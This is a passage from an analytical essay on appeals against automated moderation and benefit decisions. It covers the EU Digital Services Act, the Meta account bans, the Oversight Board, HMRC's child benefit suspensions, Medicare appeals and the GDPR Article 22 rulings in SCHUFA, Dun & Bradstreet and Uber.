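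The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets the EU's main rules on these appeals for all but small platforms. Article 20 requires a platform to run a free electronic complaint system. Users have at least six months to complain about the removal of a post, a limit on its reach, a suspended account or a loss of advertising income. A person who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must give reasons for its answer and reverse unfounded decisions.

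Article 20 also requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. This requirement applies only to complaints, so software may still make the initial decision to remove a post.

Article 20 doesn't say how much the staff must do. A reviewer who reads the post and the user's explanation is clearly enough, while a system that rejects complaints with no staff involved clearly breaks the rule. But suppose a model answers 10,000 complaints a day and an employee checks 50 of them. She could fairly say that she supervises the model, but the other 9,950 answers rest on the model alone, so on a strict reading each of them breaks the law.

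Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 if the dispute is highly complex. It can't impose a settlement, and either side can still go to court. A platform may refuse to take part if a dispute about the same post on the same grounds has already been resolved.

The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. It preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

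Meta offered to change this, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made its commitments legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will be able to explain themselves in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The Commission will close this part of the case once Meta has made the changes, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. Meta thereby avoided a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

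The text box could change the outcome for Tomas, who can now point to his caption. But these changes affect what he can send to Meta, not who reads it, so the case doesn't settle how much human involvement Article 20 requires. Another investigation may address that question more directly. *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe* (Carolan, 2026) reports that the Irish media regulator has been examining X's complaint system since November 2025.

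### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Platforms and dispute bodies publish overturn rates, the share of appealed decisions that they reverse. These rates cover only appealed decisions, so they may differ from the error rate across all decisions. The families suing UnitedHealth treated an overturn rate as an error rate.

Suppose a platform removes one million posts, and 40,000 of the removals (4%) are wrong. Users appeal 10% of the wrong removals (4,000) and 1% of the 960,000 correct ones (9,600). If the reviewers make no mistakes, they overturn 4,000 of the 13,600 decisions, or 29%. The other 36,000 wrong removals stand because nobody appealed them.

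Accurate figures can still be used to calculate the wrong error rate. A critic who treated 29% as the error rate would conclude that the platform had made 290,000 wrong removals, about seven times the real number. A spokesperson who divided the 4,000 reversals by the million removals would get an error rate of 0.4%, a tenth of the real one.

More generally, let e be the share of removals that are wrong, and let a_w and a_r be the shares of wrongly and rightly affected users who appeal. With perfect review,

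overturn rate = (e × a_w) / (e × a_w + (1 − e) × a_r).

This equals e only if both groups appeal at the same rate. Otherwise, platforms with very different error rates can report the same overturn rate:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals per million | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrongly affected users who appeal | 10% | 5% |
| Rightly affected users who appeal | 1% | 3% |
| Overturn rate | 29% | 29% |
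| Wrong removals left standing | 36,000 | 190,000 |

A falling overturn rate doesn't necessarily mean that moderation has improved, either. If platform A's reviewers became careless and caught only half of the wrong removals that users appealed, its overturn rate would drop from 29% to 15%, and 38,000 wrong removals would remain in place instead of 36,000.

Estimating the error rate requires checking a random sample of all removals, including those that nobody appealed. Meta's precision figures are meant to provide such an estimate, but Meta does the checking itself.

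According to the Commission's tally of platforms' reports under the act, EU users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed nearly 30% of them. This reversal rate would fit either platform in the table. Complaints therefore changed tens of millions of decisions, far more than the Oversight Board or any dispute body could handle.

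### What the dispute bodies report

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Ireland, is one of nine certified dispute bodies. According to RTÉ, it got its start-up money from the trust that funds the Oversight Board but says it is independent of Meta. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre made more than 10,200 decisions and took 65 days on average.

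In 7,378 of those decisions (72%), the platform did not supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. In the remaining 2,907, the centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. If the centre counted its default decisions as reversals, the overturn rate would be 88%, but that would mostly measure how often platforms fail to supply the content.

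| Type of dispute | Eligible | Decided after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left up a reported post | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

None of these percentages is an error rate. Three campaign groups supplied over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts that platforms left up, and presumably sent in clear cases of hate speech. The 35% for accounts could instead understate platforms' errors if platforms were more willing to supply content when they expected to win.

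The gap is widest for accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about them, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. The centre says platforms sometimes claimed they could not find the content, or sent only the short text from the user's profile. The user then receives a decision in her favour, but it does not address her post and the platform can ignore it.

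Platforms differ in how often they follow the recommendations of dispute settlement bodies. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports outcomes for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. In 2025, the content ended up as User Rights had recommended in almost 90% of cases involving TikTok, but in only about 13% of those involving Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. About 69% of people who complained about TikTok eventually got what they wanted, compared with under 7% of those who complained about Meta.

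User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. Missing content inflates this figure, as it does the Appeals Centre's 88%. The share was 72.1% in cases where User Rights examined the legal substance. Two of the article's five authors work for User Rights, and the other three for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. Dispute bodies also have some reason to please users, because users choose the body and platforms pay for the procedure. To limit this incentive, the act requires that a body's pay not depend on who wins.

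The platforms' early reversals are more encouraging. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before User Rights rules. These reversals settled 35.8% of completed cases, including more than half at one platform but only about 2% at another. Some of those users might not have needed a dispute body if the platform had asked for their explanation in the first place.

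### The account bans of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 thousands of Facebook and Instagram users reported that Meta had wrongly closed their accounts for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 36,000 people signed a petition accusing Meta of false bans. Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups in June but denied a wider one, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*, which summarises BBC reporting.

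Some users got an account back only after a journalist took up their case. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* describes the owner of a children's gym in Santa Barbara who lost the accounts for his business, himself and his dog, and whose appeals failed until a television station intervened. In February 2026 another station looked into four bans for "child endangerment" (Knowles, 2026, *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*). Complaints spiked again the next month, first from the Philippines and then from at least four other countries, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

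Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal with her husband, lost her accounts that March. The couple had almost a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. It never said which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the New York Times intervened, according to Constantin.

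By July 2026, a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals had more than 60,000 signatures. Meta said its older tools, not the new language models, had banned all five accounts a newspaper asked about. That is a fair point about the models, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the bans were wrong. Petition signatures aren't a reliable count, because supporters can sign and banned users may never hear of the petition. But Meta removes so many accounts that even a low error rate could produce many mistakes. In July 2025 it announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts in connection with sexualised content involving children. If 1% of those removals were mistaken, the owners of 6,350 accounts would have lost them and faced a very serious false accusation.

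Many of the banned users believe software decided both the ban and the appeal. Meta says people handle these decisions. In one case, the BBC understood that a human moderator had double-checked and upheld a man's ban in June 2025, according to a passage quoted on Slashdot. Instagram restored his account and apologised at the end of July, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him.

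The European route helps only some of these users. Hanson could go to Appeals Centre Europe, which began taking fraud cases in December 2025, but judging by its record so far, she would most likely get a default decision. The centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so an EU resident in Rodney's position would have to find another body or go to court.

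### The Oversight Board's first account case

Under its charter, the Oversight Board can hear users' appeals about posts but not about closed accounts. Its first account case came from Meta, which in January 2026 referred its ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Meta said the case created tension between safety, voice and dignity, and promised to implement the Board's ruling (Meta, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, 2026).

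Two of the account's posts had shown a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and she complained to Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint, staff removed only a different post, which had insulted her with a sexual slur. After her second complaint, they found the threats and closed the account. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live.

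The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026, upheld the ban because of the threats. The Board criticised Meta for taking so long to find them and noted that a target without contacts at the company would have had no recourse. The journalist and the gym owner were on opposite sides of moderation, but both needed a personal connection or outside publicity to get proper attention.

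More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms. Many commenters said they had been unable to appeal, that nobody had explained the ban, or that decisions seemed automatic, with no human oversight even on appeal. The Board did not itself find that human oversight was missing, and it described the commenters' accounts of appeals rejected within moments as anecdotal. People whose appeals had succeeded had little reason to write in. Still, the comments matched the complaints Board members had been receiving since 2020.

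Under the Board's principles, Meta and other platforms should let users give written reasons for an appeal and see the company's reasons for the ban, even after losing access to the account. Platforms should also tell users what part automation played, and publish how many accounts they close and under which rules. The Board considered an appeal ineffective if the same automated process reviews the same information again, so it asked platforms to prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation can end an account.

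This demand is narrower than the petition's, since the Board does not ask for a person to review every appeal and expects AI to improve some reviews. It also lets the platform decide what counts as an edge case. If a platform chose edge cases by the classifier's confidence, a high-confidence mistake like the one on the Gaza hospital video would never qualify. A better test might be whether the user has offered an explanation, such as a hacked account, that was not considered in the first decision.

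The case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations. Board member McConnell explains in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board still has no mandate to accept cases about accounts, though it hopes for more of them. McConnell also credits Meta with starting to address some of the problems, for example through an AI assistant that helps users see why a post was removed and track their appeal.

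Meta welcomed the Oversight Board's decision and pointed out that the Board had upheld its ban, according to Sarah Perez's TechCrunch report, *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026). Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reports that Meta said it would respond in two months. Because Meta chose a case where the ban was plainly justified, the ruling did not test how Meta's appeals work for someone banned by mistake.

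### The father whom the police cleared

Written reasons and a human reviewer did not help a father in San Francisco, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021 Mark, as she called him, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the photos to Google's servers, and two days later Google closed his account for harmful content. He lost his email, his family photos and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number.

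A classifier that looks for unknown images of abuse flagged these pictures. A matching bank could not have caught them, since they were new. Google said that its staff review such images before the company reports anyone. The reviewers saw the photos without the message to the doctor, and Google later told Hill that the reviewers had not noticed a rash or redness.

Mark filled in a form asking for a review and explained the infection. Google refused a few days later without giving a reason. Meanwhile, Google's report had reached the San Francisco police, who used a warrant to obtain the contents of his account, including his messages and search history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark asked him to tell Google, but he said Mark would have to do that himself. Mark sent Google the police report, but his account stayed closed.

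Google stood by its decision. It also cited a video in Mark's account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark no longer had access to the video, but thought it sounded like an innocent family moment. The police had examined the same account and had the power to charge him, so their conclusion was strong evidence in his favour. But it didn't bind Google, because a company can close an account under its own rules even if nobody has committed a crime. Mark considered suing, but decided against it when he learned it would cost about $7,000.

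In 2023 Hill reported that Google had changed its appeals process to let people accused of child exploitation provide more context, and that a mother had got her account back that way.

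## What applies while a dispute is pending

Google's revised appeals process can return an account to its owner, but the owner has no email until someone decides the appeal. The interim effect, meaning what applies to the affected person while the dispute is undecided, can matter more to that person than the final ruling. If a platform restores an election post after the vote, the author wins the appeal too late to reach people before they vote. Someone who can delay an action until review, or let it go ahead before then, therefore has considerable power over the result, even if another person makes the final decision.

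### Suspensive effect

An organisation can act first and review later, or wait to act until the review is over. In law, an appeal has suspensive effect if it stops the authorities from carrying out the decision. Appeals normally have this effect in German administrative law, with exceptions that include taxes and urgent police orders. An authority can also order immediate enforcement if it explains the urgency, and a court can then restore the suspension. The default is the opposite in the EU's own courts, where a challenge leaves the decision in force unless the judges suspend it.

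The US Supreme Court has required a hearing before officials stop some benefits but not others. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) it ruled that officials must hold a hearing before they stop a person's welfare payments, because someone with no other income can't wait for a later hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it let officials stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. Courts since then have weighed the person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake, including how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk.

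Suspensive effect preserves what a person already has. It could keep Amira's existing benefits coming, but it couldn't give her an advance that officials had never approved. Users of online platforms rarely have even this protection. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle complaints promptly, but not to restore a post while a complaint is pending.

### One hundred flagged accounts

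Suppose a platform's classifier flags 100 accounts, 30 of them wrongly, and staff need six weeks to decide. If the platform suspends all 100 at once, the owners of the 30 wrongly flagged accounts lose a combined 180 weeks of access (30 × 6). If it waits, the 70 rightly flagged accounts stay active for a combined 420 weeks (70 × 6).

Acting first causes 180 weeks of wrongful suspension, while waiting allows 420 weeks of continued activity by rightly flagged accounts. These two kinds of week may not be equally harmful. If s is the harm of one week of wrongful suspension and a is the harm of one week of continued activity, acting first does less harm when 180 × s < 420 × a, that is, when s is less than about 2.3 times a.

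| Accounts | s | a | Harm from acting first | Harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby accounts flagged for spam | 1 | 0.2 | 180 | 84 |
| Hobby accounts flagged for fraud | 1 | 5 | 180 | 2,100 |
| Small shops flagged for fraud | 10 | 5 | 1,800 | 2,100 |

The platform should wait before suspending the suspected spammers and act at once against the hobby accounts flagged for fraud. The shops are a close call, and the decision could depend on how much of the harm can be undone. If the platform later compensates wrongly suspended shops for 80% of their losses, the harm from acting first falls to 360. If fraud victims can instead get 90% of their money back, the harm from waiting falls to 210.

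Faster review always reduces harm, but it changes whether a platform should suspend accounts before review or wait only if the harm is greater in some weeks than in others. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged accounts were flagged wrongly. Suspending one of these does its owner 1 unit of harm a week for two weeks, then 5 a week because her rent falls due. Each of the 70 rightly flagged accounts does 1 unit of harm every week it stays active. If review takes six weeks, suspending first causes 660 units of harm (30 × 22) and waiting causes 420 (70 × 6). If review takes two weeks, suspending first causes 60 and waiting causes 140. The platform should therefore wait if its reviewers are slow and suspend first if they are quick.

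### Child Benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began using Home Office travel data on a large scale to find claimants who had moved abroad. When it opened an enquiry, it suspended payments at once and gave the claimant a month to prove they lived in the UK. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

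The data recorded bookings as well as actual departures, and covered only flights. Someone who flew out and came back by ferry appeared never to have returned. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* describes a mother who lost her payments after five days in New York with her son. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes another family who never left, because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People in Northern Ireland often fly home through the Republic and cross the land border. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that HMRC had investigated 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and eventually confirmed 744 (90%) as eligible.

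HMRC had piloted the method in 2024, also with immediate suspension. Experienced staff first checked payroll tax records and excluded claimants who were still working in Britain. For the rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff available and thought the check too difficult for them, so operational and policy staff decided at a workshop to move it to the end of the process. HMRC told the National Audit Office that a member of staff made each decision to suspend, but without the payroll check, these staff had little other evidence to weigh against the travel record.

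In the pilot, 61% of the claimants under enquiry turned out to be ineligible, and HMRC took this as support for suspending payments first. In the rollout, the share was 39%. If withholding a week's benefit from an eligible family is as bad as paying it to an ineligible one, suspending first did less harm than waiting in the pilot but more in the rollout. HMRC kept suspending first even though it had removed the check that helped to justify doing so. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because HMRC later let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone, and some of those it cleared may have been ineligible.

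Calls to HMRC from affected claimants rose from 141 in the week beginning 8 September to 3,205 in the last week of October. HMRC then stopped opening such enquiries, brought back a simpler payroll check, apologised and gave people four more weeks to reply. By mid-November it had automatically restarted 5,327 payments. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that it had resumed 17,048 payments by the end of December. HMRC had confirmed only about 12,800 claimants as eligible by then, so it presumably resumed some payments before reaching a decision.

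By 27 July 2026 HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with around 100 cases open. It backdated payments to those it cleared. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children would miss about £360 over eight weeks without payments. Backdating restores that money but does not cover any overdraft fees the family incurred while waiting. HMRC offered compensation for financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 had paid 51 people a total of £3,200. It could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had typically waited.

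A month's warning would have cost little compared with the estimated £60 million the rollout saved. Paying 9,300 ineligible claimants for four more weeks would have cost about £1.0 million if each had one child, or £1.7 million if each had two, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 and now gives claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It has also restored the early payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to the Republic. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of those closed involved ineligible claimants. That is better targeting than 39%, though the early closures may not be typical, since the ineligible share in the first rollout rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% two months later.

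### Leaving care or risking the bill

Medicare, the US public health scheme for older people, uses both defaults. A hospital patient who appeals her discharge in time can stay until noon on the day after the decision on her appeal without paying more than her usual share, according to Medicare's *Fast appeals*. In a skilled nursing facility, coverage ends on the date in the notice even if the patient appeals, unless an independent reviewer reverses the decision to end it. A patient who stays and loses the appeal may have to pay for the extra days.

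The same cut-off applies in traditional Medicare and in privately run Medicare Advantage plans. The figures below cover all terminations, whether or not an Advantage plan relied on a tool such as nH Predict to end coverage.

A patient gets at least two days' notice that coverage will end and must file the first appeal by noon on the day before it does. The reviewer must decide by the close of business on the day after receiving the necessary information. Under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, the plan must prove that ending coverage is right, and it pays for the extra care if it delays the decision by sending its records late. A patient who loses can ask for a second review, which may take 14 days. At a hypothetical $400 a day, she would risk $5,600 by staying that long.

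McKnight's, a trade publication for care homes, reports that this risk often makes patients reluctant to appeal. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, adds that some may leave the facility because they can't afford to lose. Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes, has come closer to suspending decisions during an appeal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), a patient could ask a managed-care plan to continue her benefits while she appealed, if the original authorisation had not run out.

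Winning an appeal may protect a nursing-home patient's coverage only until the plan sends another termination notice. Acentra, the independent reviewer for 29 states, found that 27% of Medicare Advantage plans' termination notices were repeats during the same stay. One patient received 12. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) reports that the reviewers disagreed with the plan in 77% of repeat appeals. The newsletter *News to Note* (2026) reports that they sided with the patient in 48% of all appeals by Advantage patients. A patient must win every appeal to keep her coverage, and if she has a 77% chance in each, independently of the others, her chance of winning five in a row is 27%.

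A patient may have to do a lot of work to keep coverage while a dispute is pending. Lipschutz describes an 82-year-old woman in Connecticut with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg, whose plan sent its first termination notice seven days into her stay. She appealed six terminations in about six weeks, spending an estimated 20 hours a week on the appeals, and left after the last denial. Her pressure wounds worsened and she lost the leg. Lipschutz writes for an advocacy group that helps such patients, and one case can't establish that longer care would have saved her leg.

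Since January 2025, a plan that has lost an appeal must say what has changed in the patient's condition before it tries again, according to Acentra's *Webinar Questions and Answers*. Lipschutz argues that plans give this requirement too little attention, but Acentra's data cover May 2024 to April 2025, mostly before it took effect. His group also proposes that a plan wait at least 14 days after losing an appeal before trying again, so that patients would know how long they were safe from another attempt.

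### Drivers and couriers without an income

When a work app suspends a driver, she immediately loses her income from it, and she may have no right to back pay if the company later reinstates her. In 2021 Uber Eats cut off Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, after its identity check recorded a mismatch between his selfies and his profile picture. Britain's equality regulator and his union funded his discrimination claim, which Uber settled in March 2024. Uber said that its process included human review and denied that face recognition caused his temporary loss of access. Drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam also waited years for a ruling on appeal.

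Companies sometimes have reason to deactivate a worker before a dispute is resolved. If a passenger reports an assault, letting the driver work for another week could endanger other people. A disputed rating or a blurred selfie is much less urgent. Seattle's law on deactivations, in force since January 2025, draws this distinction. It generally requires app companies to give workers 14 days' notice, so they can challenge a mistake while still earning, but allows immediate deactivation for egregious misconduct.

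### When the news has moved on

In July 2022, shortly before planned protests in Iran over compulsory hijab, Facebook removed a post that used a common protest slogan against the country's supreme leader. The Oversight Board overturned the removal in January 2023. By then the post was back online, but users could no longer use it to rally people for the protests.

A post can lose most of its audience even if the platform restores it within days. If half of a post's remaining views come each day, a five-day removal makes it miss about 97% of them. The restored post may get some of those views later, but by then any event it was about may be over.

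The same curve applies to a dangerous post that stays up. In March 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. According to Facebook, the first user report came 29 minutes after the video began, and people had viewed it about 4,000 times before the company removed it. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, over 1.2 million of them at upload. The video would have spread much further if Facebook had waited for someone to judge each copy. Delay can also leave a threat online, as happened to the journalist whose face appeared under a bullseye on Instagram.

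The harm of paying a claim while a dispute is pending depends on whether the agency can get the money back. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that fraud had cost the pandemic unemployment schemes between $100 billion and $135 billion. By May of that year, states had recovered only about $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments. Holding every doubtful claim would have stopped some of the theft, but it would also have left honest people without money just after they had lost their jobs.

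### Holds, limits and partial payments

An organisation can often impose a partial limit instead of fully suspending or waiting. In the small-shops example, suppose a partial limit prevents 80% of the fraud and does 20% as much damage to innocent shops as a full suspension. The total harm is then 780 (360 from damage to innocent shops and 420 from the remaining fraud), compared with 1,800 for a full suspension and 2,100 for waiting.

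Time limits on payment holds reduce the harm they can cause. Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline. They must tell the customer and cover any interest or charges that the delay causes. If a bank instead reports suspected money laundering and asks permission to proceed, the National Crime Agency has seven working days to refuse. If it does not reply in that time, the bank may make the payment. Because the agency must act to get more time, a forgotten case doesn't leave the payment frozen indefinitely.

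A platform can keep a post online but show it to fewer people. In October 2020, about three weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook reduced the reach of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg later recalled that this lasted five to seven days. In 2024 he told Congress that Facebook should not have done it and no longer demoted posts in the United States while awaiting a fact-check. A week of reduced reach can hurt a news story nearly as much as removal, and the author may not notice it and so never appeal.

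Partial payment is useful when the two sides disagree about only part of the amount. California requires insurers to pay the undisputed part of a claim within 30 days. If an insurer accepts $6,000 of a $10,000 repair bill, the customer can start the repairs while the two sides argue about the other $4,000. Partial payment doesn't help the customer if the insurer disputes whether it owes anything.

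A read-only account lets its owner read messages and download files but not post or send anything. Meta's temporary bans on posting work roughly like this. Read-only access would have let Mark, the father whom the police cleared, keep his email and most of his family photos. Google could hardly have let him download the pictures it suspected were illegal, but it could have blocked only those files.

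There is little published evidence on these measures. HMRC's second rollout is one of the better comparisons of notice with immediate suspension, but HMRC changed the data, the letters and the checks at the same time. A platform could learn more by randomly assigning doubtful, low-risk accounts to a partial limit or a full suspension and comparing the harm in the two groups.

### When the time runs out

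Short deadlines can end a dispute before anyone has reviewed it, for example if a nursing-home patient misses the noon cut-off for appeals. In 2024 the US government changed the rules so that late appeals go to the independent reviewer and patients who leave the facility keep their right to appeal, according to the American Hospital Association (2024). Medicare's guidance still tells patients who miss the deadline to contact their plan, so a patient who follows it might appeal to the company that ended her coverage.

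Meta gives Instagram users 180 days to appeal against a suspension, after which it permanently disables the account. Users have 15 days from Meta's final decision on their post to appeal to the Oversight Board. HMRC ends the benefit of a claimant who doesn't reply, but she can still ask it to reconsider. As some families did so and supplied more evidence, the number of claims HMRC counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in February 2026 to 9,300 in July.

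Deletion is harder to undo than a missed deadline. Suppose a platform erases a closed account after 180 days. The owner appeals on day 100, the platform rejects the appeal on day 120, and she goes to a European dispute body, which takes 90 days. She wins on day 210, but the platform has already erased the account and can't restore it. The platform could avoid this by stopping the deletion clock whenever somebody appeals, which would require only some storage. Mark's files survived by chance, because the San Francisco police had a copy of his account on a thumb drive, which he was trying to get from them.

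## What the law requires of a human reviewer

EU data protection law gives people stronger rights against a decision that software makes alone than against one that a person helped to make. Companies and agencies therefore have a reason to involve a person, and a court may later have to decide whether that person did so little that the software still made the decision alone.

### Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if she has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let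 her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities last revised in 2018, a decision can still be "solely" automated, and so fall under Article 22, even if an employee clicked "confirm". Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the human step must be more than symbolic, and that whoever takes it must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer needs more than this to correct mistakes, but the guidelines set no minimum time per case and don't protect a reviewer whose manager penalises disagreement.

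### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave its first major ruling on Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its business partners, rather than SCHUFA itself, made the decisions.

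The court found three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court held that "decision" includes the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. For the third condition, the court relied on a German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. Because the bank drew "strongly" on the score, producing the score was itself an automated decision.

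The court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the special explanation that Article 15 requires. The bank might owe her one, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The score therefore still falls under Article 22 when a bank employee signs the refusal. The court also read the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if no customer objects.

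It is less clear how strongly someone must draw on a score. A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about what banks do. If a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, that looks like "almost all cases". If it refuses 600 after reading their payslips, the answer is much less obvious, and the court gave no number. Even 970 refusals wouldn't prove that the scores caused them, because people with low scores often have low incomes too. A careful court would ask what the bank would have done without the score.

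The reasoning also fits less well when one agency both calculates the score and decides the case, as in many benefit systems. That agency already has the information that OQ's bank lacked, so there is no gap to close. But the broad definition of "decision" would still apply, and a national court could rule either way.

The CJEU left open whether German law validly permits SCHUFA's scoring. The German court had serious doubts because the national statute regulates the use of a score, not its creation. The case went back to that court for an answer, as the South African law firm Michalsons notes.

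### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person must learn

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

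An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had to explain itself or give proper reasons for not doing so. The company sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that CK had received enough information. She sued again. The court in that case appointed an expert, who recommended giving her the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

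The CJEU instead reasoned that people can't use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, so they have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, CK might learn that she would have got the contract with two more years at her current address.

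That kind of explanation helps a person contest a refusal, since she can check whether the company has her address history right. It is less useful for judging whether address history should count at all. A company could also mention only the most respectable of several changes that would each have reversed the result.

The CJEU rejected the Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests in that case. The CJEU did not specify how to weigh them. The ruling also gives CK no general right to see the data she would need to test the explanation herself, so she may have to rely on an official to test it. The judgment came more than five years after the 2019 ruling in her favour.

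### Uber and Ola: what the reviewers did

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet concerned scores that software produced without human help. In the Amsterdam cases against Uber and its competitor Ola, at least one company said people had reviewed the result.

Uber had permanently closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that its software first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of its risk team then made the decision, and internal protocols required them to examine facts besides the software's output. The team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case.

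In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's position. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* recounts that Uber had described a thorough investigation by a specialised team. The Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than a "purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers).

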